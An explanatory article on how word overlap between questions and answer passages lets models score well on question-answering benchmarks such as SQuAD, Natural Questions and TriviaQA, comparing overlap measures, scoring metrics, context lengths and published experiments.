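# Word overlap between questions and answers as a shortcut in question-answering benchmarks

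## What question-answering benchmarks test and how word overlap is counted

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a computer system finds information in text. One of the best known is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The workers marked each answer in the paragraph, so the answer string, the short text that counts as correct, is always copied from the passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the answer string for the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

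In this example, as in many benchmarks, the question shares words with the answer sentence (the sentence that contains the answer string). Both contain "precipitation" and, apart from one letter, "fall". A program could find that sentence by looking for shared words, without understanding what it means. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to prevent this with an interface that reminded workers to avoid the paragraph's wording and blocked copying and pasting. Some overlap remained, and researchers have since been studying how much it inflates scores.

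### Reading a passage and finding one

In reading comprehension, the system receives a question and a passage that contains the answer. In open-domain question answering, it receives only the question and must first find a suitable passage in a large collection such as Wikipedia. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, tested their system DrQA both ways on the same SQuAD questions. DrQA gave exactly the reference answer to 69.5% of the questions when it received the right paragraph, and to 49.4% when it received the right article with no indication of the paragraph. When it had to search about five million articles, and used a slightly simplified reading model, it gave exactly the reference answer to 27.1%.

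Failed searches explain only part of that fall, since an article containing the answer string was among the first five results for 77.8% of the questions. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the questions, whose writers had a particular paragraph in front of them. In *ReQA*, Ahmad, Constant and colleagues (2019) give the example "What instrument did he mostly compose for?", which is clear only alongside the article on Chopin. They also note that the strongest reading models of that time compared the words of the question directly with the words of the passage, which is far too slow to repeat for every text in a large collection.

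The DrQA figures are out of date. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems passed the human F1 score of 91.22 on the SQuAD reading task in September 2018 and reached 95.38 in 2020. Such high scores make it more important to know what they measure.

### Exact match and F1

Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer after the scoring program removes punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of words in the system's answer that occur in the reference answer, recall (R) is the share of words in the reference answer that occur in the system's answer, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "November 2014" and the system returns "in November 2014", exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. If the system returns only "2014", precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and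 F1 is 0.67. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions.

When a question has several reference answers, a system's answer is scored against the closest one. For "Where did Super Bowl 50 take place?", SQuAD accepts both "Levi's Stadium" and "Santa Clara, California". Some datasets provide fewer reference answers. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) cite a question about the name of a flight from NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. The reference answer is "93", so a system that returns "Flight 93" scores zero on exact match and 0.67 on F1.

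F1 also measures word overlap, but between a system's answer and the reference answer, not between the question and the answer. It penalises long answers heavily. In *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026), on questions with short reference answers, copying an entire passage of about 355 tokens (words or pieces of words) earned an F1 of only 4.9, while copying the single best sentence earned 45.0. Choosing that sentence required the reference answer, which a real system would not have, but the result suggests roughly how high a system could score just by finding the right sentence.

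### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without the skill the dataset's makers meant to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position instead of shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout (an in-distribution test), but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed (an out-of-distribution test).

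Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which is a pattern in the data, from the decision rule that a model actually learns. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, use "shortcut" for the pattern itself. Counting shared words can establish only that the opportunity exists, so finding out whether a model uses it requires experiments on the model.

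Ho and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a SQuAD question that can be answered by matching words. The question, about geology, begins "Finding what helps to determine" and then names two kinds of fault. The answer sentence begins "Finding the key bed" and names the same two kinds. A reader who has never heard of a key bed can find the answer by comparing the two sentences.

### Overlap with what?

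Studies of word overlap compare the question with different texts, often under similar names, and the results are not interchangeable.

A question usually shares few words with the answer string, because people leave out of a question the thing they want to know. A model may still have learned to favour answers that repeat the question's words. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) lists this as the "shared words" shortcut, and separately lists choosing an answer because it is near question words in the passage.

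That second habit exploits overlap between the question and the answer sentence, which can lead a system to the right sentence even when the answer itself shares no words with the question. Overlap with the whole passage is a looser measure. As a share of the question's words, it is always at least as high as overlap with the answer sentence, since the passage includes that sentence, but the additional matches may be far from the answer. They help a search system find the passage but may do little for a reader who already has it.

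### The formulas

Ahmad and colleagues use what they call query coverage, the percentage of the question's tokens that also appear in the answer sentence. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, keep the same denominator but look for the words anywhere in the passage:

overlap = (question words that occur in the passage) / (all question words)

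Shinoda and colleagues' two worked examples come from a passage about the iPod. "Where is Royal and Western Infirmaries located?" scores 5/8, or 0.62, and "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" scores 4/14, or 0.29. The first question has seven words and the second has twelve, so the denominators are correct only if punctuation marks count as tokens. The shares would be 5/7 and 3/12 if only words counted. Shinoda and colleagues also keep stop words (very common words such as "the" and "in"), reasoning that these can also be clues to the right answer.

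*TyDi QA* (2020), which introduced a benchmark in eleven languages, counts the tokens that a question shares with a 200-character window around the answer string, leaving out the 100 most frequent tokens. The English questions in TyDi QA share 0.38 tokens on average, compared with 1.52 for XQuAD, whose question writers had seen the answers. A raw count is easy to interpret, but a long question has more chances to match than a short one.

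Other researchers use measures from ROUGE, a family that Lin designed for judging summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share. With the question as the summary and the passage as the reference text, ROUGE-1 precision is the number of matches divided by the length of the question, which is almost the same as the formula of Shinoda and colleagues. Recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the passage. If each word of a ten-word question occurs once in a 150-word passage, precision is 100% and recall is under 7%.

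None of these measures accounts for word order. Lin compares "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both share three of their four words with the first sentence, although the last reverses who killed whom.

### One question counted by hand

Sugawara and colleagues illustrate the differences with a SQuAD question: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The answer is "November 2014". The sentence containing it opens "In November 2014, Sony Pictures Entertainment was targeted by hackers" and continues with the release of details from "confidential e-mails between Sony executives". They print the first twenty words of this sentence, followed by parts of two more.

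Three of the ten question words, "hackers", "Sony" and "Pictures", occur in the answer sentence. Stemming, which cuts off endings so that "e-mail" and "e-mails" count as the same word, adds a fourth match. Removing the stop words "when", "did", "into" and "the" doesn't change the matches but reduces the denominator from ten to six.

| Text compared with the question | How the words are counted | Result |
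|---|---|---|
| Answer string | Exact forms | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Answer sentence | Exact forms | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Answer sentence | Stemmed | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Answer sentence | Stemmed, no stop words | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Answer sentence | Exact forms, divided by the sentence's length | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| All three sentences, as printed | Exact forms | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The extra match in the last row is the word "the", from a sentence about memos that has nothing to do with the date.

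Such choices can move a question from one category to another. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) uses the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller of the two word lists, after reducing words to their dictionary forms and removing names, determiners and question words. Without "Sony" and "Pictures", the hackers question has two matches out of six, or 0.33, which falls in the paper's "low" band, ending at 0.4. Shinoda and colleagues measure the share of the question's words that appear anywhere in the passage and set the threshold at 0.3, so the same question counts as high-overlap.

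How word forms are treated matters even more in languages with many word endings. *PolQA* (2022) presents 7,000 Polish trivia questions with Wikipedia passages that annotators found by searching freely. Relevant passages contain 15.5% of the question's words when exact forms are matched, and 35.6% when dictionary forms are matched. Overlap figures for two datasets can therefore be meaningfully compared only if the same program counted both.

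### When overlap is a problem

Relevant text usually shares words with a question because both are about the same things. People skimming an encyclopedia article for an answer also look for the question's words and similar ones. In *PolQA*, passages that annotators confirmed as relevant had a higher word overlap with the question than those they rejected (35.6% against 28.7%, comparing words by dictionary form). Chen and colleagues deliberately built this signal into DrQA. For each passage word, the reading model received three yes-or-no marks showing whether the word occurred in the question as written, in lower case or in its dictionary form. Removing these marks lowered F1 on SQuAD from 78.8 to 77.3. Also removing the component that pairs similar words, such as "car" and "vehicle", lowered it to 59.4.

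Word matching is a problem when a system can score well with it alone. Simple matching was not enough on SQuAD as a whole. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a baseline that took its candidate answers from the sentences with the most words in common with the question. It reached an F1 of about 20, against 51 for a statistical model with many more features. A system that finds the right sentence must still choose which phrase in it to return.

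A second simple rule can close that gap. "When" calls for a date, and "November 2014" is the only date in the text that Sugawara and colleagues print. The neural system they tested in 2018 answered the question correctly, and did so again after they cut the question to the single word "When". A correct answer here is no evidence that the system understood the sentence, or even that it matched any words.

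High overlap alone does not show that word matching would succeed, because the right text must also share more words with the question than its rivals do. *PolQA* includes a second set of passages, collected by using BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to find candidates and a neural model to choose among them. Overlap in dictionary forms rose to 51.5% for the relevant passages, but it reached 47.9% for the irrelevant ones. Both figures are far higher than for the passages that people found by free search, but the gap between relevant and irrelevant passages is smaller, so the number of shared words is a weaker guide to which passage is relevant.

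The problem persists with newer models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model's error rate on synthetic questions fell from 0.285 to 0.029 when it was given definitions. Many of the questions shared words with the definitions, and the paper notes that part of the gain may come from matching those words to the answer options.

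## How SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA differ in overlap and length

How many words a question shares with its answer sentence depends largely on what the questioner had seen. The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them. Quiz authors wrote TriviaQA's questions knowing the answer, but they weren't working from the passage a model later receives. Natural Questions consists of Google searches by people who were looking for an answer and hadn't chosen a text to find it in.

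### Who wrote the questions

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave each worker a Wikipedia paragraph of at least 500 characters and asked for up to five questions in about four minutes. A quick way to write a question is to take a sentence from the paragraph and replace the answer with a question word. For example, one passage contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and the worker asked "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The worker avoided the word "thronged", as instructed, but six of the question's eight words still occur in the answer sentence. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues note in *Natural Questions* that SQuAD's writers often borrowed part of the paragraph. Shinoda and colleagues found that questions generated by models trained on SQuAD had even more word overlap with the passage than the human questions used to train them.

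Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, worked in the opposite order, collecting questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites before looking for texts that might contain the answers. They sent each question to the Bing search engine, removed trivia sites from the results and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also added Wikipedia articles about the people, places and things named in the question. After they discarded documents without the answer string, 95,956 questions remained.

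Joshi and colleagues collected TriviaQA's documents after the questions had been written, so the quiz authors could not copy from them. However, quiz questions often contain several clues, and each clue can match words in a document. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, point out that people who already know the answer tend to include hints that someone who really needed the information would not. One TriviaQA question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, and describes the campaign as an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea. Of the question's 29 words, 20 occur in a sentence that describes the campaign. Only eight occur in the next sentence, which names the answer, *The Guns of Navarone*, so a program that chose the sentence with the most shared words would choose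 the wrong one.

For Natural Questions, Kwiatkowski and colleagues took Google queries of at least eight words that several people had entered within a short period. They kept queries that looked like questions and had a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator then marked the part of the page that answered the question, usually a paragraph, and if possible a short answer within it. Annotators found a suitable paragraph, table or list for 49% of the questions, and a short or yes/no answer for 36%.

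One of these questions is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", and the answer is "jet-black". The sentence containing the answer describes Booth's height, hair and build, refers to him as "he", and shares only "was" and "hair" with the seven-word question. *TyDi QA* explains more generally that people who have not seen the answer are not prompted to use its words or grammar.

Searching for a text after the question is written can restore some of the overlap. The search engines received the question as the query, so pages that repeated its words were more likely to enter the dataset. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a bias towards answers that traditional search can already find, and it affects both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The bias probably applies more to the page than to the answer sentence. For example, Booth's name is the title of his page, but it does not occur in the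 sentence about his hair.

### What the counts show

Ahmad and colleagues compared SQuAD and Natural Questions by the same method. On average, 31.7% of the tokens in a SQuAD question also occur in the answer sentence, compared with 24.3% for Natural Questions. SQuAD questions average 10.1 tokens and Natural Questions 9.1, so a question shares roughly 3.2 tokens with the answer sentence in SQuAD and 2.2 in Natural Questions.

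Overlap varies much more than that within each dataset, with a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points for SQuAD and 16.9 for Natural Questions. If both distributions were bell-shaped, a randomly chosen SQuAD question would have a higher overlap than a randomly chosen Natural Questions one only about 61% of the time. A question's dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether word matching would help answer it. The comparison also covers only part of Natural Questions, about 74,000 questions whose short answer is a single phrase in a paragraph, and leaves out answers in tables and lists.

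Overlap with the whole passage is higher. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) reports that 53% of the words in SQuAD questions also occur in the passage, or 49% when only content words count. For OneStopQA, a reading comprehension dataset that the paper uses in its eye-tracking research, the figures are 46% and 38%. Shared pairs of adjacent words are a better sign of copied phrasing than shared single words. The paper finds that SQuAD questions share 20% of their word pairs with the passage, and OneStopQA questions share 12%.

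To keep question writers from seeing the answer, TyDi QA showed them only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked for a question that this text did not answer. A writer who saw "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. TyDi QA then paired each question with an article found through a Google search. By the count described in the previous section, the English questions share an average of 0.38 tokens with the text around the answer string. The figure is 0.91 for MLQA, a multilingual dataset with SQuAD-style questions, and 1.52 for XQuAD, which translates 1,190 SQuAD questions into ten languages.

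The order is the same in other languages. In Arabic, the averages are 0.26 for TyDi QA, 0.61 for MLQA and 1.29 for XQuAD. In Russian, they are 0.16 for TyDi QA and 1.13 for XQuAD. Comparisons across languages are less reliable because, as in Polish, the same word can appear with different endings. In a Russian question about the distance from Uranus to Earth, the names of both planets have different endings in the question and in the answer sentence, so a program that compares exact forms doesn't count them as matches.

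### What a transfer test can tell

If models trained on SQuAD rely on high overlap, they should do badly on TyDi QA. A 2020 experiment in *TyDi QA* appears to confirm this. It tested multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages, on a simplified version of the task in which the model received a passage containing the answer. The model reached an average F1 of 56.4 after training on SQuAD and 79.0 after training on TyDi QA's own questions.

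However, SQuAD is entirely in English and both averages exclude English, so the model trained on SQuAD was tested on eight languages in which it had seen no training questions. On the English questions, it scored 73.4, compared with 76.8 for the model trained on TyDi QA. That gap is only 3.4 points, so most of the 22.6-point gap in the averages probably comes from the change of language.

The remaining 3.4 points may not be due to overlap either, since the two datasets also differ in their topics and types of question. But SQuAD contains far more English questions than TyDi QA, which may have made the gap smaller. *TyDi QA* concludes that SQuAD-style questions have very limited value for training a model to answer questions like its own, but the English scores don't support so strong a conclusion.

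### The missing figure for TriviaQA

None of these counts includes TriviaQA, and the closest evidence comes from questions that researchers labeled by hand. Joshi and colleagues examined 100 TriviaQA questions with their Wikipedia documents and found that in 41% of them, the main link between the question and the answer sentence was a synonym. Rajpurkar and colleagues had put 33.3% of 192 SQuAD questions in the same category. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the wording varies more in TriviaQA than in SQuAD.

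These labels are not a substitute for a word count. Both papers illustrate the synonym category with questions that have a high overlap:

- In SQuAD, the question "What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called?" goes with a sentence in which the cycle "is sometimes referred to" as something else. Five of the seven question words occur in the sentence.
- In TriviaQA, "Who wrote the novel The Eagle Has landed?" goes with a sentence that describes *The Eagle Has Landed* as a book by the writer Jack Higgins. Five of the eight question words occur in it.

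A question can need a synonym for one important word and still share most of its other words with the sentence. Two teams also did the labelling, and they may have used different criteria.

A word count for TriviaQA would depend on the passage chosen, because the dataset provides questions, answers and whole documents but does not mark an answer sentence. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) needed one correct passage per question to train a search model, so it used the highest-ranked BM25 result that contained the answer string. Overlap measured on these passages would be high partly because BM25, a keyword search, selected them.

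### Why one comparison ranks SQuAD last

Jurczyk, Deshmane and Choi (2018), in *Analysis of Wikipedia-based Corpora for Question Answering*, found what looks like the opposite. They compared SQuAD with three other datasets, in which a program must choose the right sentence from a list of candidates, and SQuAD had the lowest overlap by an F1 measure. The questions in WikiQA are queries to the Bing search engine. Crowdworkers wrote the questions for the other two, SelQA and InfoboxQA. Half of the SelQA questions are paraphrases of the other half, written to reduce overlap. The candidates in InfoboxQA are single lines from the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages.

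| Dataset | Words per question | Words per candidate | Share of question words that match | Share of answer-sentence words that match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 6.4 | 25.4 | 46.7% | 11.1% | 17.0 |
| SelQA | 11.1 | 25.3 | 32.8% | 17.0% | 20.2 |
| SQuAD | 11.3 | 27.9 | 32.3% | 12.2% | 16.5 |
| InfoboxQA | 9.4 | 9.2 | 26.8% | 35.7% | 28.1 |

The share of question words in SQuAD, 32.3%, is almost the same as the 31.7% that Ahmad and colleagues found. The disagreement comes from the F1 measure. Suppose a question of *q* words and an answer sentence of *a* words have *m* words in common. The matching share is *m*/*q* for the question and *m*/*a* for the sentence, and combining the two gives

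F1 = 2*m* / (*q* + *a*)

F1 therefore falls when either text gets longer, even if the number of matching words stays the same. SQuAD has the lowest F1 of the four datasets because its texts are long, not because few words match. Its questions and candidates are both the longest, at about 39 words together, compared with 32 for WikiQA and 19 for InfoboxQA. Multiplying the share of matching question words by the length of the question gives about 3.7 shared words for SQuAD, 3.6 for SelQA, 3.0 for WikiQA and 2.5 for InfoboxQA. With these numbers, the formula gives F1 values of about 19 for SQuAD and WikiQA, 20 for SelQA and 27 for InfoboxQA. These values are rough because they combine averages instead of individual questions, but before rounding their order matches the published one.

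WikiQA's questions are search queries, like those in Natural Questions, yet they have the highest share of matching words in the table. Length probably accounts for part of this too. The average WikiQA query has only 6.4 words, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues excluded queries of fewer than eight words from Natural Questions. A very short query may contain little besides the name of its topic, which the answer sentence is likely to repeat. WikiQA and Natural Questions both have less overlap than SQuAD when it is measured in words instead of percentages.

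For keyword search, the number of useful words in a question seems to matter more than the percentage of overlap. Jurczyk and colleagues used each question to search 28.7 million Wikipedia paragraphs. The first five results included the right paragraph for 35.1% of SQuAD questions and 34.1% of SelQA questions, but only 12.5% of WikiQA questions. They attribute the low WikiQA figure to short queries, which contain few words to match.

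### How long the texts are

*TyDi QA* also argues that overlap matters. In 2020, systems had mostly solved datasets whose question writers had seen the answers, such as SQuAD, while Natural Questions and QuAC remained largely unsolved. But these datasets also differ in passage and answer length, which can affect scores independently of overlap.

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) converted five datasets to the same format and reported the average number of words in each part. In QuAC, one crowdworker asks questions about a Wikipedia article and another answers by selecting text from it. The people who wrote NewsQA's questions about CNN articles saw only a headline and summary.

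| Dataset | Question | Context | Answer string |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10 | 120 | 3 |
| Natural Questions | 9 | 96 | 4 |
| TriviaQA | 15 | 746 | 2 |
| QuAC | 7 | 395 | 14 |
| NewsQA | 8 | 709 | 4 |

TriviaQA has the longest questions and contexts but the shortest answers. SQuAD and Natural Questions look very similar because of how Sen and Saffari prepared the data. They kept only the Natural Questions examples for which an annotator had marked a paragraph, and gave the model that paragraph. In the original task, the model receives the entire Wikipedia page and must also recognise when the page has no answer.

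*LongT5* (Guo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) used Natural Questions to test a model designed for long inputs. Inputs in this version average 6,696 tokens, with a median of 4,486. Tokens and words are different units, but finding an answer in thousands of tokens is a different task from finding one in 96 words, because a human annotator has already done most of the searching in the short version.

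Contexts for TriviaQA vary even more. Joshi and colleagues report an average of 2,895 words per document, but a question can have several documents, and researchers cut or combine them in different ways. In *RoR*, Zhao, Bao and colleagues (2021) used the Wikipedia documents to test a method that reads long texts in pieces. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) used SQuAD and TriviaQA to build data for training models to follow a text even when it contradicts what they have learned. They shortened any TriviaQA text over 2,000 characters to a 1,600-character window around the answer.

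| Version of TriviaQA | Average context length |
|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues, with long texts cut to a window | 1,313 characters |
| Sen and Saffari, from Wikipedia documents | 746 words |
| Joshi and colleagues, one document | 2,895 words |
| Zhao and colleagues, from Wikipedia documents | 11,222 tokens |
| Guo and colleagues, from Wikipedia and web pages | 69,083 tokens |

TriviaQA is therefore a "long-context" benchmark in some versions but not in others. Published averages can be inconsistent even within one paper. Zhao and colleagues give 6,589 tokens in their introduction and 11,222 in their table of training data. Input length can also vary widely between questions, which an average doesn't show. The median in Guo and colleagues' version is 45,011 tokens, about 24,000 below the mean, because some inputs are extremely long, with the longest exceeding a million tokens.

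Shortening a text can create a new shortcut. When researchers keep only a window of text centred on the answer string, the answer will usually be near the middle, and a model trained on enough of these windows could learn to select answers from that position. Only a separate test could show whether models do this.

### When a long context adds little difficulty

More text does not always make a question much harder. Guo and colleagues trained the smallest version of their model on Natural Questions, and it gave exactly the reference answer to 55.7% of the questions with input limited to 512 tokens and to 58.1% with a limit of about 12,000. Most pages are far longer than 512 tokens, so the model lost only 2.4 points while missing most of the text.

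There are at least two possible reasons. Most questions in Natural Questions have no short answer, and a model can get credit for recognising this, perhaps without finding any particular sentence. Wikipedia articles also tend to put their most important facts at the top. *TyDi QA* tested how much this helps with a program that always chose the article's first passage without reading the question, so none of its score came from word overlap. Across ten languages other than English, the program reached an average F1 of 30.2 at choosing the right passage, compared with 63.1 for multilingual BERT. In Arabic, the scores were 64.7 and 81.7.

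### How answer length affects scores

To earn an exact match, a system must begin and end its answer in the right place. People often disagree about where those places are. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's SQuAD answers against those of others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most of the differences were in optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". An answer that is a single name or number leaves less room for disagreement.

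F1 softens the penalty more for longer answers. If a system returns a correct answer of *n* words plus one unnecessary word, precision is *n*/(*n* + 1), recall is 1, and F1 is 2*n*/(2*n* + 1). F1 is therefore 0.80 for an answer of two words, the average length in TriviaQA, 0.86 for three words, the average in SQuAD, and 0.97 for 14 words, the average in QuAC. Exact match is zero in every case. The same mistake lowers F1 more on a dataset with short answers, although systems have fewer chances to make it there.

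Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, ran four neural systems and an older statistical model on 10,570 SQuAD questions. For most of the systems, the share of wrong answers rose with the length of the reference answer up to about seven words, then fell slightly. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that very long answers are often almost complete sentences that answer simpler questions. Answers of more than 16 words are too rare for reliable estimates.

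These systems were much better at finding the right sentence than at choosing the right words from it. The best, DocQA, took its answer from the correct sentence for 93.8% of the questions, but gave exactly the reference answer for only 71.6%. About 22 of its 28 percentage points of error therefore came from choosing the wrong words within the right sentence, where word overlap helps less. The 2020 SQuAD scores in the previous section imply that later systems made far fewer errors of both kinds.

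The effect of an answer's length is hard to separate from the effect of its type. Rajpurkar and colleagues' statistical model from 2016 had an F1 of 72.1 on dates, 46.5 on common noun phrases and 31.2 on verb phrases. People's scores fell much less, from 93.9 on dates to 82.4 on verb phrases. Rajpurkar and colleagues say the model did well on dates and numbers because a passage usually contains only a few of them and most of these answers are single tokens.

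Natural Questions has less word overlap than SQuAD, but its questions more often reveal that the answer is a person or a date. In the versions that Ahmad and colleagues compared, 53% of the questions from Natural Questions begin with "who" or "when", compared with 16% of those from SQuAD. Word overlap may therefore help a model less on Natural Questions, while looking for a person or a date may help it more.

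### How many answers there are to choose from

A short passage also limits the number of possible answers. A text of *L* words contains *L*(*L* + 1)/2 unbroken sequences of words. A 120-word passage, the SQuAD average, has 7,260, and a 746-word text has 278,631. Allowing only answers of up to five words reduces these numbers to 590 and 3,720. Most of these sequences make no sense as answers, which narrows the choice further. Rajpurkar and colleagues' random-guessing program chose only among grammatical phrases and reached an F1 of 4.3 on SQuAD without using the question.

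In open-domain question answering, a system has far more possible answers to choose from. Lee and colleagues divided Wikipedia into more than 13 million blocks of text, each with over 2,000 possible answers, for a total of more than 26 billion. A system cannot find the right one just by looking for a date or a name. It must first use the question to narrow the search, which makes overlap between the question and the passage more useful.

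Within SQuAD, however, Wadhwa and colleagues found no consistent relationship between passage length and errors. Their systems were almost as accurate on longer passages as on shorter ones. Ju and colleagues report that half of SQuAD's passages have no more than about 700 characters, so this result covers only a narrow range of lengths and may not hold for a full Wikipedia page.

In longer texts, the answer string may also occur in places that don't answer the question. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, where the answer is "seven". One sentence in Wikipedia describes the state's seven congressional districts, and another describes Alabama as one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. Both contain "Alabama" and "seven", so a program that checks only for the answer string would accept either as evidence.

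The documents in TriviaQA have the same weakness, because Joshi and colleagues selected them by checking for the answer string. A person checked a sample and found that the Wikipedia documents contained the facts needed to answer 79.7% of the questions, and the web documents 75.4%. On the remaining questions, a model can still score by returning the answer string from a document that does not support it.

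Researchers sometimes remove long answers before testing. To make an open-domain version of Natural Questions, Lee and colleagues discarded the Wikipedia pages, kept only questions with a short answer, and dropped every answer of more than five tokens. They reasoned that longer answers often look like excerpts from a text rather than standard answers. This left 87,925 of the 307,373 original training questions. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* lists the same numbers of questions for its own tests.

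The filter makes sense for a task in which the system may find the answer in any text, since different texts rarely contain the same long phrase. But it also removes many of the answers that are hardest to match exactly, and the open-domain version uses exact match as its score. Results on this version and on the original Natural Questions therefore differ in the questions, the typical length of the answers, and whether the system had to find the passage itself.

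## Splitting datasets into easy and hard questions

A dataset's average overlap is a poor guide to how many of its questions a simple rule could answer, or to whether systems do better on those questions than on the rest. In 2018, Sugawara and colleagues examined both points in twelve reading comprehension datasets. They cut off most of the question in one test, and in the other checked whether the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

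Both ideas are older than SQuAD. In *Looking Under the Hood*, Breck, Light and colleagues examined systems from the TREC-8 question-answering evaluation of 1999. Systems then commonly found the answer sentence by the words it shared with the question, and picked a phrase from it by the expected type of answer, such as a person or a date. Breck and colleagues found that both methods were limited in how well they could separate the right answer from other candidates.

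### Reading only the start of the question

For SQuAD, NewsQA and TriviaQA, Sugawara and colleagues used BiDAF, a neural reading model from 2017 that had once held the best score on SQuAD. They gave it the passage and either the whole question or its first four, two or one words. It reached these F1 scores:

| Part of the question | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 77.2 | 56.4 | 49.3 |
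| First four words | 44.6 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| First two words | 25.0 | 30.3 | 18.5 |
| First word | 14.9 | 23.8 | 12.5 |

Four words make up half of the average NewsQA question but only a fifth of the average TriviaQA question, which partly explains why BiDAF's score fell so little on NewsQA. Given only the first two words, BiDAF earned at least half credit on 22.4% of SQuAD questions, 29.7% of NewsQA questions and 20.0% of TriviaQA questions. Answering most questions in all three datasets therefore takes more than those two words.

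A single word can be enough when the passage contains only one possible answer of the right type, as in the question about the Sony hackers. Sugawara and colleagues found just one plausible candidate for only ten of the 60 SQuAD questions they read and four of the 60 NewsQA questions, yet NewsQA was the dataset where BiDAF did best with one word. This may be because the NewsQA question writers had seen only a headline and summary, so they probably asked about the main event, which news articles usually report near the top. A model could learn to prefer names and dates from the first few sentences.

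In a few datasets, the rest of the question hardly affected scores. The questions in QAngaroo are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship" followed by "Henry VI of England". BiDAF's F1 was 49.3 with the whole entry and 47.5 with only the first part.

### Looking for the sentence with the most shared words

For the other test, Sugawara and colleagues stemmed the question words, dropped stop words and counted how often the remaining words occurred in each sentence of the passage. They then checked whether the sentence with the highest count contained the answer string. A sentence picked at random from a passage of *n* sentences would contain the answer string about one time in *n*, which gives the chance rates below.

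| | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per passage | 5.2 | 30.3 | 28.5 |
| Chance of picking the right sentence | 19% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Answer in the most similar sentence | 76.3% | 46.3% | 20.5% |
| BiDAF's F1 on these questions | 80.6 | 59.7 | 65.1 |
| BiDAF's F1 on the other questions | 66.4 | 53.5 | 45.2 |

Word matching beats chance by a factor of four in SQuAD, six in TriviaQA and fourteen in NewsQA. SQuAD's factor is the lowest only because its passages are so short. They average 5.2 sentences, so even a perfect rule could not beat chance by more than a factor of 5.2. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between chance and 100% that word matching covers. By that measure SQuAD is the most vulnerable at 71%, followed by NewsQA at 44% and TriviaQA at 18%.

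The true chance rates are probably somewhat higher. An answer string can occur in several sentences, especially in TriviaQA, where nobody marked the right one. Long sentences also tend to match more of the question's words and are more likely to contain any given answer.

Passage length cannot explain the difference between NewsQA and TriviaQA, whose passages have about the same number of sentences. The many clues in a quiz question may be responsible, since they can point to the wrong sentence, as in the question about *The Guns of Navarone*. The TriviaQA figures are less certain than the others because they come from only 430 questions, of which 88 had the answer in the most similar sentence.

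The rule would also do worse where the relevant text shares only slightly more words with the question than the rest of the passage does. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* reports that questions in OneStopQA share 33% of their words with the part of the passage needed for the answer and 28% with the rest. The difference is larger for shared word pairs, at 10% and 3%.

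Word matching can succeed even when a question shares few words with the sentence that contains its answer, because a single shared word may be enough to identify that sentence. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues, 2020) cites an example from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are meant to require several passages. The question asks for the 2010 population of a city identified only by its distance and direction from a closed Air Force station. A reader should first work out which city that is, but "2010" occurs in only one sentence, which contains the answer.

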